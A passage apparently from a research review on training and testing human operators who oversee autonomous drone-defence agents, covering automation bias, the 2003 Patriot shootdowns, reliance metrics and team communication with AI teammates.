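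The number of runs is also hard to reconcile with the procedure, which gave each person 30 to 40. The researchers used 500 winning runs flown by these 11 people. At a success rate of 64%, that would take about 780 attempts, or an average of 71 each. Some people probably flew far more runs than others, and so reached very different points on their learning curves.

Keeping only the wins makes sense for teaching an agent, which shouldn't copy failures. But it removes every run in which a correction led to a loss, such as when an operator pulls a drone away from a good position and the intruder gets through. The result therefore shows that agents learn well from successful corrections, but not how often people's corrections succeed. The agents may also have won some round-two runs without any help from the operator, so a reader would need the number of takeovers in each winning run to know what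 the corrections contributed.

Operators could also run the simulation at normal, double or five times normal speed, which adds another uncontrolled difference between them. Someone who chose double speed had half as long to notice a mistake, so a study that compares people should use the same speed for everyone.

### The missing score

In the abstract of the airport paper, Islam and colleagues state that human-AI collaboration outperforms both people and autonomous agents, but they do not report a success rate for people and trained agents defending the airport together. They support the claim with two other findings. Agents that had learned from corrected runs did better than other agents, but the researchers tested them flying alone. Participants also rated their own performance higher when they made corrections, but these ratings do not measure how often they succeeded.

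*A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, came closer. In its test, three drones attacked a restricted zone guarded by five defending drones. The two attackers nearest the zone were decoys for the third. A simple rule sent each defender after the closest attacker, so the decoys drew the defenders away from the real threat. When a human expert helped direct the defenders, the team stopped the attack.

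This is a good example of what a person might add, because the agents had never met a decoy and the person could see what was happening. But the paper shows only the flight paths from one failure and one success, with a single expert and no success rate, so it doesn't establish how often a newly trained operator would spot a decoy. It also reports that advice during training improved the agents, and that 20% advice worked better than 10%, while copying the adviser all the time worked badly. The advisers in those training experiments were software standing in for people.

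The airport research has good scores for people alone and for agents alone, but none for the team. Repeating the experiment could provide team scores with little extra work, since the simulator already records who wins each run.

### The reconnaissance study

The airport participants had to learn how the agents behaved during the task. Bowers and colleagues tested whether it helps to teach people how an agent behaves beforehand. Their 60 participants, aged 18 to 39, came from a local university, and nearly all played a lot of video games. Each played the reconnaissance game in a team with its scripted agent. The team had four minutes to find out which targets on the map were hostile and then how far the hostile ones could reach, which meant flying close enough to take damage. The researchers had made the agent's aircraft tougher than the person's, so it was better to give the agent the dangerous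 work.

The participants formed three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about how the agent chose its path and what it was good and bad at. Another played a practice round with the agent. The control group learned only that the agent would help and how to command it. The reading group and the control group also played a practice round, but without the agent. Everyone then played four scored rounds, which stopped once a minute for questions about situation awareness.

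| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Quiz on the agent's behaviour (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice with the agent | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |
| Control | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |

The 20-point gap between the best and worst groups is tiny compared with the differences between people in the same group. Quiz scores did not differ significantly either, and situation awareness was similar in all three groups. On these measures, familiarisation with the agent had no detectable effect.

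The groups did play differently at first, however. In the first two rounds, people who had read about the agent or practised with it were more likely to send it on the dangerous jobs. Those who had practised let the agent run itself more often, because they had already seen what it would do. Six people in the other groups said they were reluctant to try that setting in a scored round because they didn't understand it. By the last two rounds the groups were playing similarly, because the control group had worked out what the others had learned beforehand.

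The effect of familiarisation on strategy might therefore have looked large in a study that tested only the first round and almost absent in one that tested only the fourth. The early rounds may matter more to an armed force, because a crew that meets a new agent on its first mission doesn't get three more missions to catch up.

A drawback of the document was that it quickly taught people that the agent could take the risks, and many then left all the danger to it. This strategy earned about 1,300 points, with 600 for identifying every target and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged. The highest scores also required a bonus for finishing early, worth up to 1,260 points in one case, and the agent could not identify every target in time by itself. People who had read the document rarely took the risk of helping it, so their scores were close together. Eight of them also said that they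 needed a round or two before they could use what they had read.

People who practised with the agent experimented more but understood less about why it did things, and they reported more effort and frustration than the other groups. The researchers measured workload only once, after the fourth round, when strategies had converged, so it is unknown whether familiarisation made the first round easier.

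Seven of the 60 people micromanaged the agent. They sent it waypoint after waypoint, neglected their own aircraft, and often became overwhelmed, took heavy damage or lost the round. Other participants never sent the agent a command, and overall the amount of control made no significant difference to the score. Some people need to learn when to leave an agent alone, and researchers cannot identify them from a group average.

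In interviews, 23 participants said it had helped to know how the agent made decisions, and 13 mentioned its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the exact formulas behind its priorities useless during play. In the two groups that had learned about the agent, people with AI experience scored lower on the quiz than those without, 1.45 against 2.11, perhaps because they assumed the agent worked like systems they already knew.

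The study's scores are hard to read as a learning curve because all participants played the same four maps in the same order. Average scores fell between the second and third rounds in every group, probably because the third map was harder, not because people got worse. Varying the map order between participants would have let the researchers separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of the maps.

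Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration. This fits their results, in which the document gave people the right strategy early and exploration seemed to stop them from clinging to it.

### When the agent learns too

So far only the person has been learning. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a team in which both members learn from each other. They track six quantities: the person's expertise, the AI system's competence, shared situation awareness, trust, the authority the AI system holds, and the person's workload. Each rises or falls at a rate that depends on the others. The person's expertise $H$, for instance, changes at the rate

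$$\dot{H} = \alpha_1 F_{HA} - \beta_1 C$$

where $F_{HA}$ is the feedback the person gets from the AI system, $C$ is workload, and $\alpha_1$ and $\beta_1$ set how much each counts. Good explanations speed learning up and a heavy workload slows it down.

The model simulated an invented hour in a planning cell, where a person and an AI system judge whether the expected harm to civilians from an operation would be proportionate to its military value. For about thirty minutes both learned, trust grew, and the AI system slowly gained authority. Then, while uncertainty was high, trust collapsed and the AI system lost that authority. The assessment was favourable for only 44% of the hour. In the model, a result this low means delaying, replanning or calling off the operation.

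The study had no human participants. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and the rules, so the AI system loses authority under uncertainty because they built the model that way. Some of the rules also look doubtful. Taken literally, the equation for expertise makes a busy enough person lose knowledge, not just gain it more slowly. The printed equation for workload makes workload fall faster when the AI system has less authority, although the text describes the system's authority as a way of taking work off the person.

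The model is more useful as a list of things to measure. It suggests that people learn an agent's habits badly when they are overloaded. A study team could test this by teaching the habits to one group slowly and to another at full speed. Maathuis and Cools also cite an experiment by van den Bosch and colleagues with people and a robot in a search-and-rescue task. Structured learning together improved people's understanding of their partner but did not necessarily improve the team's results. This finding resembles that of the reconnaissance study and is a good reason to measure understanding and performance separately.

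### A training procedure

A study team can teach the interface first, then the dynamics, then how the agents behave, because each makes the next easier to learn. Operators can't attend to where the intruder is going while they are still looking for the correct mouse button, and they can't tell whether an agent is about to miss an interception until they can judge one themselves.

At each stage, operators should practise until they reach a stated standard rather than for a fixed time. The standards below are examples for the airport simulator, and a team would set its own after trying them on a few people.

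| Stage | What the operator practises | Standard before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Sending named drones to marked points, with no intruder | Ten correct commands in a row, each within four seconds |
| Dynamics | Marking where a moving intruder will be in 20 seconds, then steering drones to stop it | Eight of ten marks within 50 metres, and no clear improvement over the last ten runs |
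| Agents' habits | Reading a short description, watching agents fly alone, then predicting whether they will succeed | Spots at least seven of ten coming failures, with at most two false alarms in ten successes |

The standard for habits counts failures and successes separately because, in the harder scenario, an operator who always predicts success is right about 80% of the time without having learned anything. The practice set needs as many failures as successes. The instructor should also tell operators that failures are much rarer in normal runs, or they may start the experiment with too little trust in the agents.

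Operators should then get some unscored time to explore what happens when they leave the agents alone and when they overrule them. The instructor can use this time to look for micromanagers. An operator who sends forty commands in a run that the agents would have won unaided could watch the same run replayed without the commands.

Some people will not reach the standard in the time available. If the researchers drop them without saying so, only the quick learners will remain and, as in the airport study, it will be unclear whom the results describe. The study's report should state how many fell short and, if possible, give their results separately.

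#### Balancing the order

Half of the operators, chosen at random, should steer first and correct second, and the other half should do the reverse. Suppose correcting agents saves three seconds per response, and practice alone cuts an operator's average from 27.2 seconds in the first forty trials to 17.7 in the next forty, as in the earlier learning curve. If everyone steers first, the averages are 27.2 seconds for steering and 14.7 for correcting, so the saving appears to be 12.5 seconds. With the order balanced, the averages are 22.4 and 19.4, which gives the true saving of three seconds.

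Balancing the order of the two jobs fails if one job teaches more than the other. Steering all five drones probably teaches their dynamics better than watching agents does, so people who steer first may gain more in their second round than people who correct first. The team can check by comparing the two groups on their first rounds only, before anyone has done the other job. If the result differs greatly from that of the full data, the first-round result is safer to rely on, although it compares different people.

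Both halves should face the same scenarios, in an order that varies from person to person. The workload questions should cover the round just finished and keep their standard wording.

#### Plotting performance by trial

Before comparing averages, the team should plot each operator's performance against trial number. Response time, or the intruder's distance from the zone when a drone stops it, will show a trend much sooner than wins and losses, because a single run can only be won or lost.

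If the curve is still falling steeply when measurement begins, the familiarisation period was too short. A sudden drop for one person usually means they have found a new strategy, and the researchers should check the log or ask them what it was. A curve that rises late in the session suggests tiredness, and the remedy is a break or fewer runs. The researchers should examine each person's curve before averaging them, since three sudden drops can average out to one smooth and misleading curve.

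### Updates and fading skill

Operators need retraining when developers replace the agent, even with a better one. Islam and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues on the trade-off between how much an update improves an agent and how well the updated agent matches what people have learned to expect. Experienced operators may be affected most, because they have the most to unlearn.

Operators don't need to repeat the whole course after the agent is updated. The researchers can build the retraining from the comparison of the old and new agents they made before the update, using the runs where one succeeded and the other failed. Operators should see both the runs where they no longer need to step in and those where they now do. They then take the prediction test again with the new agent. A new plot of their speed by trial will show whether the old habits have gone, because operators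 who still expect the old agent tend to get slower before they get faster.

Skill also fades without practice. Anderson (1999) reports that the time people take to recall something grows with the time $T$ since they learned it:

$$\text{response time} = A + B\,T^{d}$$

with $A$, $B$ and $d$ fitted to the data. Suppose an operator responds in 20 seconds one day after training, with $A$ at 15 seconds, $B$ at 5 and $d$ at 0.3. The response takes 24 seconds after a week, 29 after a month and 39 after six months. The loss is fastest at the start, so a short refresher a week or two after the course may be worth more than a long one after a year. The formula comes from memory experiments, and researchers have disputed its exact shape much as they have that of the power law of practice. A study team would do better to measure fading in its own operators by calling a few of them back after a month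 and giving them the three tests again.

A study that spreads its sessions over several weeks has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an operator who steers drones in one session and corrects agents three weeks later has both learned and forgotten in between. Repeating the interface and dynamics tests at the start of each session takes a few minutes, and an operator who falls below the standard should practise until they meet it again before data collection begins.

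## Testing whether people notice and correct the agents' errors

Operators who pass the prediction test at the end of their training can spot a failing agent when they know that half the examples contain a failure. In service, failures may come weeks apart and without warning. To find out whether operators still catch them, researchers have to make the agents fail during the study.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

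If an airport agent makes an error on one flight in 200, an operator who checks every flight closely finds nothing wrong on the other 199, and neglects the radio and the other drones while checking. Most people gradually check less, and usually nothing goes wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced both complacency and automation bias to the way people divide limited attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it independently. People skip the check most often when they are busy.

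The operator's picture of the situation then goes out of date, and catching up delays the first command. Pausing the simulation shortly before a staged failure to ask SAGAT questions shows how much of the situation the operator was missing. Some participants should face the failure without a pause, because the questions may make operators more alert.

Endsley's "automation conundrum" predicts that people will be less likely to notice and correct an agent's errors as the agent gets better, and there is some evidence for this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

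When an agent makes a mistake, the operator can make two kinds of error in response. In an error of omission, the operator does nothing because the agent raised no alarm, for example when it loses track of an intruder and the operator doesn't notice. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, such as a request to stop a police aircraft.

### What happens as machines do more of the job

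Jamieson and Skraaning, in their reply to Kaber, discuss the main attempt to combine the evidence, a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted the degree as higher if the machine did more at a given stage of the work or took over a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

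They ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means the measure always rose as automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average match with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
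| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve results while the machine worked, and to worsen them when people suddenly had to do the job by hand. Six of the experiments compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose an action. In these, the correlation between more automation and better results was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The second figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so its exact size means little. Still, the airport agents choose and carry out their own actions, which puts them in the riskier group.

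Rankings show the direction of an effect but not its size, so readers can't use the table to work out how many more intruders would get through. Participants in all but four of the experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting how people work with complex systems also apply here. If they are right, a study team has to test its own operators with its own agents.

### Automation bias in national security decisions

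*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its tail. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

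After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it most.

But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the percentages measure how readily people yield to advice, not how often an algorithm misled them. The task was also very hard for the public. In practice rounds without time pressure, the average participant got 2.65 answers out of five right, when guessing would give 2.5, so participants had good reason to take advice.

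Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier pictures, where a person could check the advice by eye. They estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, while civilians treated the two almost the same.

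This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training protects people from being misled, because the cadets had also taken AI courses, answered three years later than the civilians, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The adjusted figures probably understate how easily the civilians were misled, because those figures seem to include cases where the person's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice.

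The same problem affects the other half of the result. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This figure is based on about as many cases as there were easy pictures on which people received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include cases where the advice agreed with the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. A study of how often people reject good advice should count only the cases where the advice differs from their first answer.

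Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

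The Patriot software classified aircraft and missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show, and did not answer. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as a missile heading straight at them.

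The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry, although a later US Army Research Laboratory report gives less than ten seconds. They fired in self-defence and within their rules. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The training focused on recognising generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

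Another Patriot unit later shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Army laboratory's report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

In the official US review, a Defense Science Board task force (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries shared too little information with other air defence systems. Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a war with about 41,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. The task force called for more operator involvement and control,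 with new software, displays and training to support it.

A low error rate can mislead a crew. The task force reported two mistakes in 41,000 friendly flights, a rate of about 0.005%, but real missiles were so rare that those two mistakes made up 18% of everything the crews fired at.

The general who commissioned Hawley's work saw a "lack of vigilance" in the crews. Hawley's team put more of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The crews also lacked other ways of checking. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, and it had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. A more alert crew would have had little other information to act on, though it could have waited. Researchers should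 therefore check whether operators could have known that the agent was wrong before testing whether they noticed.

Today's drone threats, however, create pressure to reduce human control. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, thinks people should begin inside the decision loop and eventually move outside it, because the time to respond has shrunk to seconds. His company sells such systems, but the time pressure is real and was also why Patriot was so automatic.

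### Counting how people rely on the agents

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Calibrated reliance means avoiding both, so researchers need to know for each decision whether the agent was right and what the operator did.

Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and is right in 80 of them.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
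|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | 78 | 2 |
| Agent is wrong | 14 | 6 |

If every rejection of a wrong proposal leads to the right decision, the team makes 84 correct decisions (78 plus 6), four more than the agent would make alone. This total makes the operator look effective, even though they let 14 of the 20 wrong proposals (70%) through.

A second operator might accept 70 of the right proposals and 6 of the wrong ones. This team also scores 84, but the operator accepts only 30% of the wrong proposals and rejects 12.5% of the right ones, compared with 2.5% for the first operator. If accepting a wrong proposal brings down a police aircraft and rejecting a right one causes a short delay, the second operator is far safer, even though the two teams have the same score.

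Researchers can also ask whether the first operator fails to see the errors or sees them and hesitates to overrule the agent. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It measures how well a person tells wrong proposals from right ones as

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong proposals rejected}) - z(\text{share of right proposals rejected})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first operator scores −0.52 plus 1.96, or 1.44, and the second 0.52 plus 1.15, or 1.67. The two are about equally good at telling right from wrong, but the first demands much stronger evidence before rejecting anything. A sharper display would probably help this operator less than clear permission to say no.

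If an operator accepts 14 of 20 staged errors, their true acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 48% and 85%, so a study should pool several operators or stage more errors before drawing conclusions.

For advice that comes as a number, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

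If an operator thinks an intruder will arrive in 60 seconds, hears an estimate of 40 from the agent and settles on 50, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight measures only how far people move towards the advice, so researchers still have to split the results by whether the advice was right.

The airport agents act without asking, so the operator has nothing to accept or reject. Researchers can save the simulation at each takeover and rerun it from that point without the operator, perhaps twenty times because the sensor errors vary. If the agents win 18 of the 20 reruns, the takeover was probably unnecessary. Researchers can count a run as a missed error if the operator did nothing and the intruder got through, provided that a command could still have made a difference.

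Researchers should also measure the delay before each takeover, but the average can mislead because it excludes operators who never respond. If 12 out of 30 operators respond to a failure after nine seconds and the other 18 never respond, the average delay of nine seconds looks excellent. Researchers should therefore report the share who responded in time before the average delay.

### Why trust questionnaires can't replace the count

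Asking operators how far they trust the agents measures an attitude rather than behaviour, though it is much easier than testing whether they notice and correct errors. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it was "quite low".

In the West Point experiment, cadets and civilians scored almost the same on a scale of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. Neither a person's trust score nor their background in AI predicted whether they would follow wrong advice.

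Hawley saw this in practice when the Army tested new Patriot software. Testers wanted to assess the operators' part mostly with questionnaires, but operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". An operator who has missed an error has no reason to report it. Questionnaires are still useful afterwards for finding out why someone who missed 70% of the errors felt no need to check.

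### Staging the failures

If agents fail in one run in five, as the airport agents do in the harder scenario, operators see a failure every few minutes and keep looking for the next one. They are alert only because the agents fail so often, so a study with this failure rate will overestimate how well operators would catch the errors of an agent that fails once in 200 flights.

The agents' first failure is the most useful to study, because operators are on guard after it. Each participant can supply only one first failure. Suppose 30 people each complete 40 runs, with a single failure between runs 25 and 38. That gives 30 first failures at a rate of one in 40 runs, still five times the real rate. If 12 people catch the failure, the true share of people who would catch it could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%.

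A second group of 30 people can show how much the failure rate matters. They meet failures in every fifth run and then the same late failure as the first group. Comparing groups of this size can reliably reveal a large difference, such as 40% of people catching the late failure in one group and 75% in the other, but not a small one.

Researchers also have to decide how visible a failure should be. Operators can easily notice a drone that flies away from the intruder, but may miss one that picks a slightly poor angle. The evidence must be on the operator's screen early enough for them to give a useful command. Researchers can check this by showing a recording to a few experienced people and telling them it contains a failure. If they can't find it, an operator's failure to notice it isn't evidence of inattention. Kahn and colleagues similarly left out their harder pictures because nobody could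 have checked the advice on them.

The best source of realistic failures is runs that the agents lost on their own. A study should include errors of omission as well as commission. Kahn and colleagues could not test omission because their participants always gave an answer before receiving any advice and so could never fail to act. A failure that affects all five drones at once, such as a wrong label on the intruder, is also worth staging, because agents that share software can make the same mistakes.

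Participants should know that the agents can make mistakes, which is true, but not when the mistakes will happen. The researchers should vary which run contains the failure from person to person, because participants may talk to each other, and explain afterwards that the failure was staged.

### Showing the agent's plan, reasons and uncertainty

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed agent transparency, the best-known approach to making agents easier to check. It has three levels of information, which show what the agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen and how sure it is. At the airport, the display could draw a drone's projected path, note that the drone is closing off the northern approach, and give its estimated chance of interception.

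In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues, people directed a mix of uncrewed vehicles while an agent recommended two plans for each mission. Participants' decisions improved as the display showed more levels of explanation, and neither workload nor response time increased. The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had good reason to read the explanations. It is unclear whether they would still read them after a month without an error.

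In a related experiment led by Julia Wright, giving people some of the agent's reasoning reduced complacency, but adding detail that was harder to interpret increased it again. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs make people think critically about the advice and check it themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

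Language models make errors harder to notice because they explain everything fluently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes how such explanations make advice seem more credible. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of people answering questions with AI help, the features of an explanation that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer. A language model could also describe an airport agent's reasons, but the agent has no plan, so the description would be a well-written guess.

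A display of uncertainty also has to be accurate. If it shows a 90% chance of success and the agents succeed 70% of the time, operators who follow it carefully will rely on the agents too much. Before showing the figures to anyone, the study team can check them against a thousand runs without people.

### Asking for the person's view first

Another remedy is to make operators commit to their own judgement before they see the agent's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several versions of this idea with ordinary explanations. The versions that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. Soldiers may soon find a way round an interface they dislike.

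*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered first and then saw suggestions from two AI systems. Teams that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Agreement from one system also misled teams that began with a wrong answer, and they then missed the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

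A wrong answer in a question game has minor consequences, so the percentages may not carry over to defence. The effect of agreement matters more, because people may be tempted to use a second AI system to catch the first one's errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* proposes having several agents audit advice. This should work if the agents make different mistakes. If two agents were trained on the same data, they may make the same error, and their agreement may make the operator more confident in it.

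Asking first also takes time. In the earlier queue simulation, ten extra seconds per interaction kept an operator with five agents busy 80% of the time. Asking first therefore makes sense only for decisions that are rare and hard to undo, such as whether an unknown aircraft is an intruder.

### Practising failures

Letting operators experience agents' failures is more effective than warning them that agents can fail. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people in a simulated process control plant, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had some trainees experience rare failures of an automated adviser. These trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though the training did not eliminate complacency. The researchers measured how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting a recommendation. An airport study could measure checking in the same way by hiding each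 drone's sensor readings until the operator clicks on them. The clicks would show who is checking even while the agents are right.

The Defense Science Board's task force recommended similar training for Patriot crews, with confusing scenarios that contained "unbriefed surprises" (quoted in Hawley). The surprise matters because a crew that knows when a false alarm is coming practises responding to it but not noticing it.

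Commanders need to see how many staged errors each crew catches, because a crew can complete its exercises without performing well. The crew must not expect these errors. Before the 2006 test of the new Patriot software, the unit completed its training events without reaching its performance targets. During the test, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent".

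Practice with failures takes training time and can make operators too suspicious of the agents. A crew that has seen six failures in an afternoon may start overruling agents that are right. Researchers can check for this by counting how many correct proposals operators reject before and after the exercise, and by testing again a month later, when both the caution and the skill at catching errors may have faded.

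Each remedy needs the same test as the original team, with one late failure per person and a record of time and workload. If a new display raises the share of operators who catch the failure from 40% to 60% but slows every command by four seconds, the intruder gets 40 metres closer each time, even when the agents are right.

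## Testing how the team communicates and recovers

An operator who catches an agent's error often has to tell somebody else about it. Suppose the operator recognises the aircraft the drones are closing on as a police patrol, but only the airport's duty officer can call the drones off. If the operator assumes the officer has seen this too and says nothing, the drones carry on.

Teams depend on work that isn't part of any member's individual task. Members pass on information before anyone asks for it, time their actions to fit together, and cover for a colleague who is overloaded or cut off. Researchers who score each member separately will miss this work.

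### What members know about each other

A shared mental model is the common understanding that lets team members work together without discussing every step. Chen and colleagues divide it into a task model, which covers goals and procedures, and a team model, which covers roles and what members expect of each other. An operator with a good team model knows that the duty officer needs to hear about a police patrol and how soon.

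Researchers define a team's situation awareness in two ways. The National Academies use Endsley's definition, in which every member must know what their own job requires. A study team can test this by giving each member SAGAT questions. Nancy Cooke's group, which runs the drone-crew simulator, looks at what the team does. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) defines awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event, so a study team has to stage such an event to test it.

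Knowledge and teamwork do not always improve together. In one of the group's experiments, 20 crews became better at working together over five missions. Members rated how closely pairs of terms such as "altitude" and "zoom" were related, and their ratings were no more alike after the fifth mission than after the first. The group theorizes that a team's thinking consists more of its exchanges than of what its members know. The result fits this theory, but a test with so few terms could easily have missed a change.

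### An AI agent in the pilot's seat

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), the same group had an AI agent act as pilot in its simulated drone crew. For each target, the navigator has to send the pilot the speed and height limits, the pilot and photographer have to agree on a speed and height within them, and the photographer has to report a good picture before the drone can move on. The crew did all this by typed message.

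The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the agent on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and attention. Thirty crews each flew five 40-minute missions. The pilot was the agent in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and a researcher in the last ten. The researcher followed a script, asking for information and passing it on at the right moments.

| Average score | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot | Variation linked to type of pilot |
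|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 | 45% |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 | 56% |
| Target handling | 820 | 866 | 939 | 40% |
| Teamwork, as rated from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 67% |

Mission scores start at 1,000 and fall with every alarm, missed target and delay. The target-handling score also starts at 1,000 and loses a point for each second the drone spends at the target, plus 200 for a bad or missed photograph. The expert crews' 119-point lead over the AI crews on this score is therefore equivalent to about two minutes per target.

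The expert crews' average mission score was 1.6 standard deviations above the novice crews' and 1.1 above the AI crews', both large effects. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the AI crews did as well as the novice crews on this measure, but with ten crews of each kind, the true difference could be anywhere from 45 points in the novices' favour to about 130 in the AI crews'. The agent also stopped answering its crewmates in four missions, and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates, so the AI crews' average leaves out some of the agent's worst failures.

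The agent flew well with simple software partners, averaging 889 over 120 test runs, which was better than the novice pilots managed. With human crewmates, its average fell to 608. The Hanabi agents also did much better with software partners than with people. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) later published the comparison in a journal as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*.

### How one member changes the others

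Researchers call it "pushing" when members offer information unprompted and "pulling" when they ask for it. The expert crews pushed the most.

| Average number of messages | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
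| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Novice and expert crews asked fewer questions as they gained experience, probably because members had learned what the others needed. AI crews asked few questions from start to finish. On these averages, AI crews both requested (pulled) and volunteered (pushed) less information than the other crews, although Cooke and colleagues describe them as pulling more than they pushed.

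*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), a later review of the group's experiments, calls this effect entrainment, in which one member changes how the others communicate. The agent could identify its own needs but not its crewmates', and they came to communicate less too. The expert pilot led crewmates to communicate more.

A common summary of these counts is the anticipation ratio, which Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) use in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*:

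$$\text{anticipation ratio} = \frac{\text{pieces of information passed on}}{\text{requests for information}}$$

A high ratio of updates to questions should mean that members foresee each other's needs. But the AI crews, which communicated worst, have the highest ratio because they hardly asked for anything. Dividing the updates in the table by the average number of questions gives about 2.6 for the AI crews, 1.8 for the novice crews and 1.7 for the expert crews. Researchers should always report both counts beside the ratio.

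Merely believing that a crewmate is software can also change how people communicate. In an earlier experiment, all 20 crews had a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a computer. Mission scores were almost identical (256 and 259), but according to the 2019 review, the crews told they had a computer pilot planned less and handled targets less efficiently. They also sent more suggestions (696 against 511), though this gap could be due to chance. They liked their pilot better and reported a lower workload by the last mission. When asked afterwards, 90% said they had suspected a human, but the question itself may have prompted that answer.

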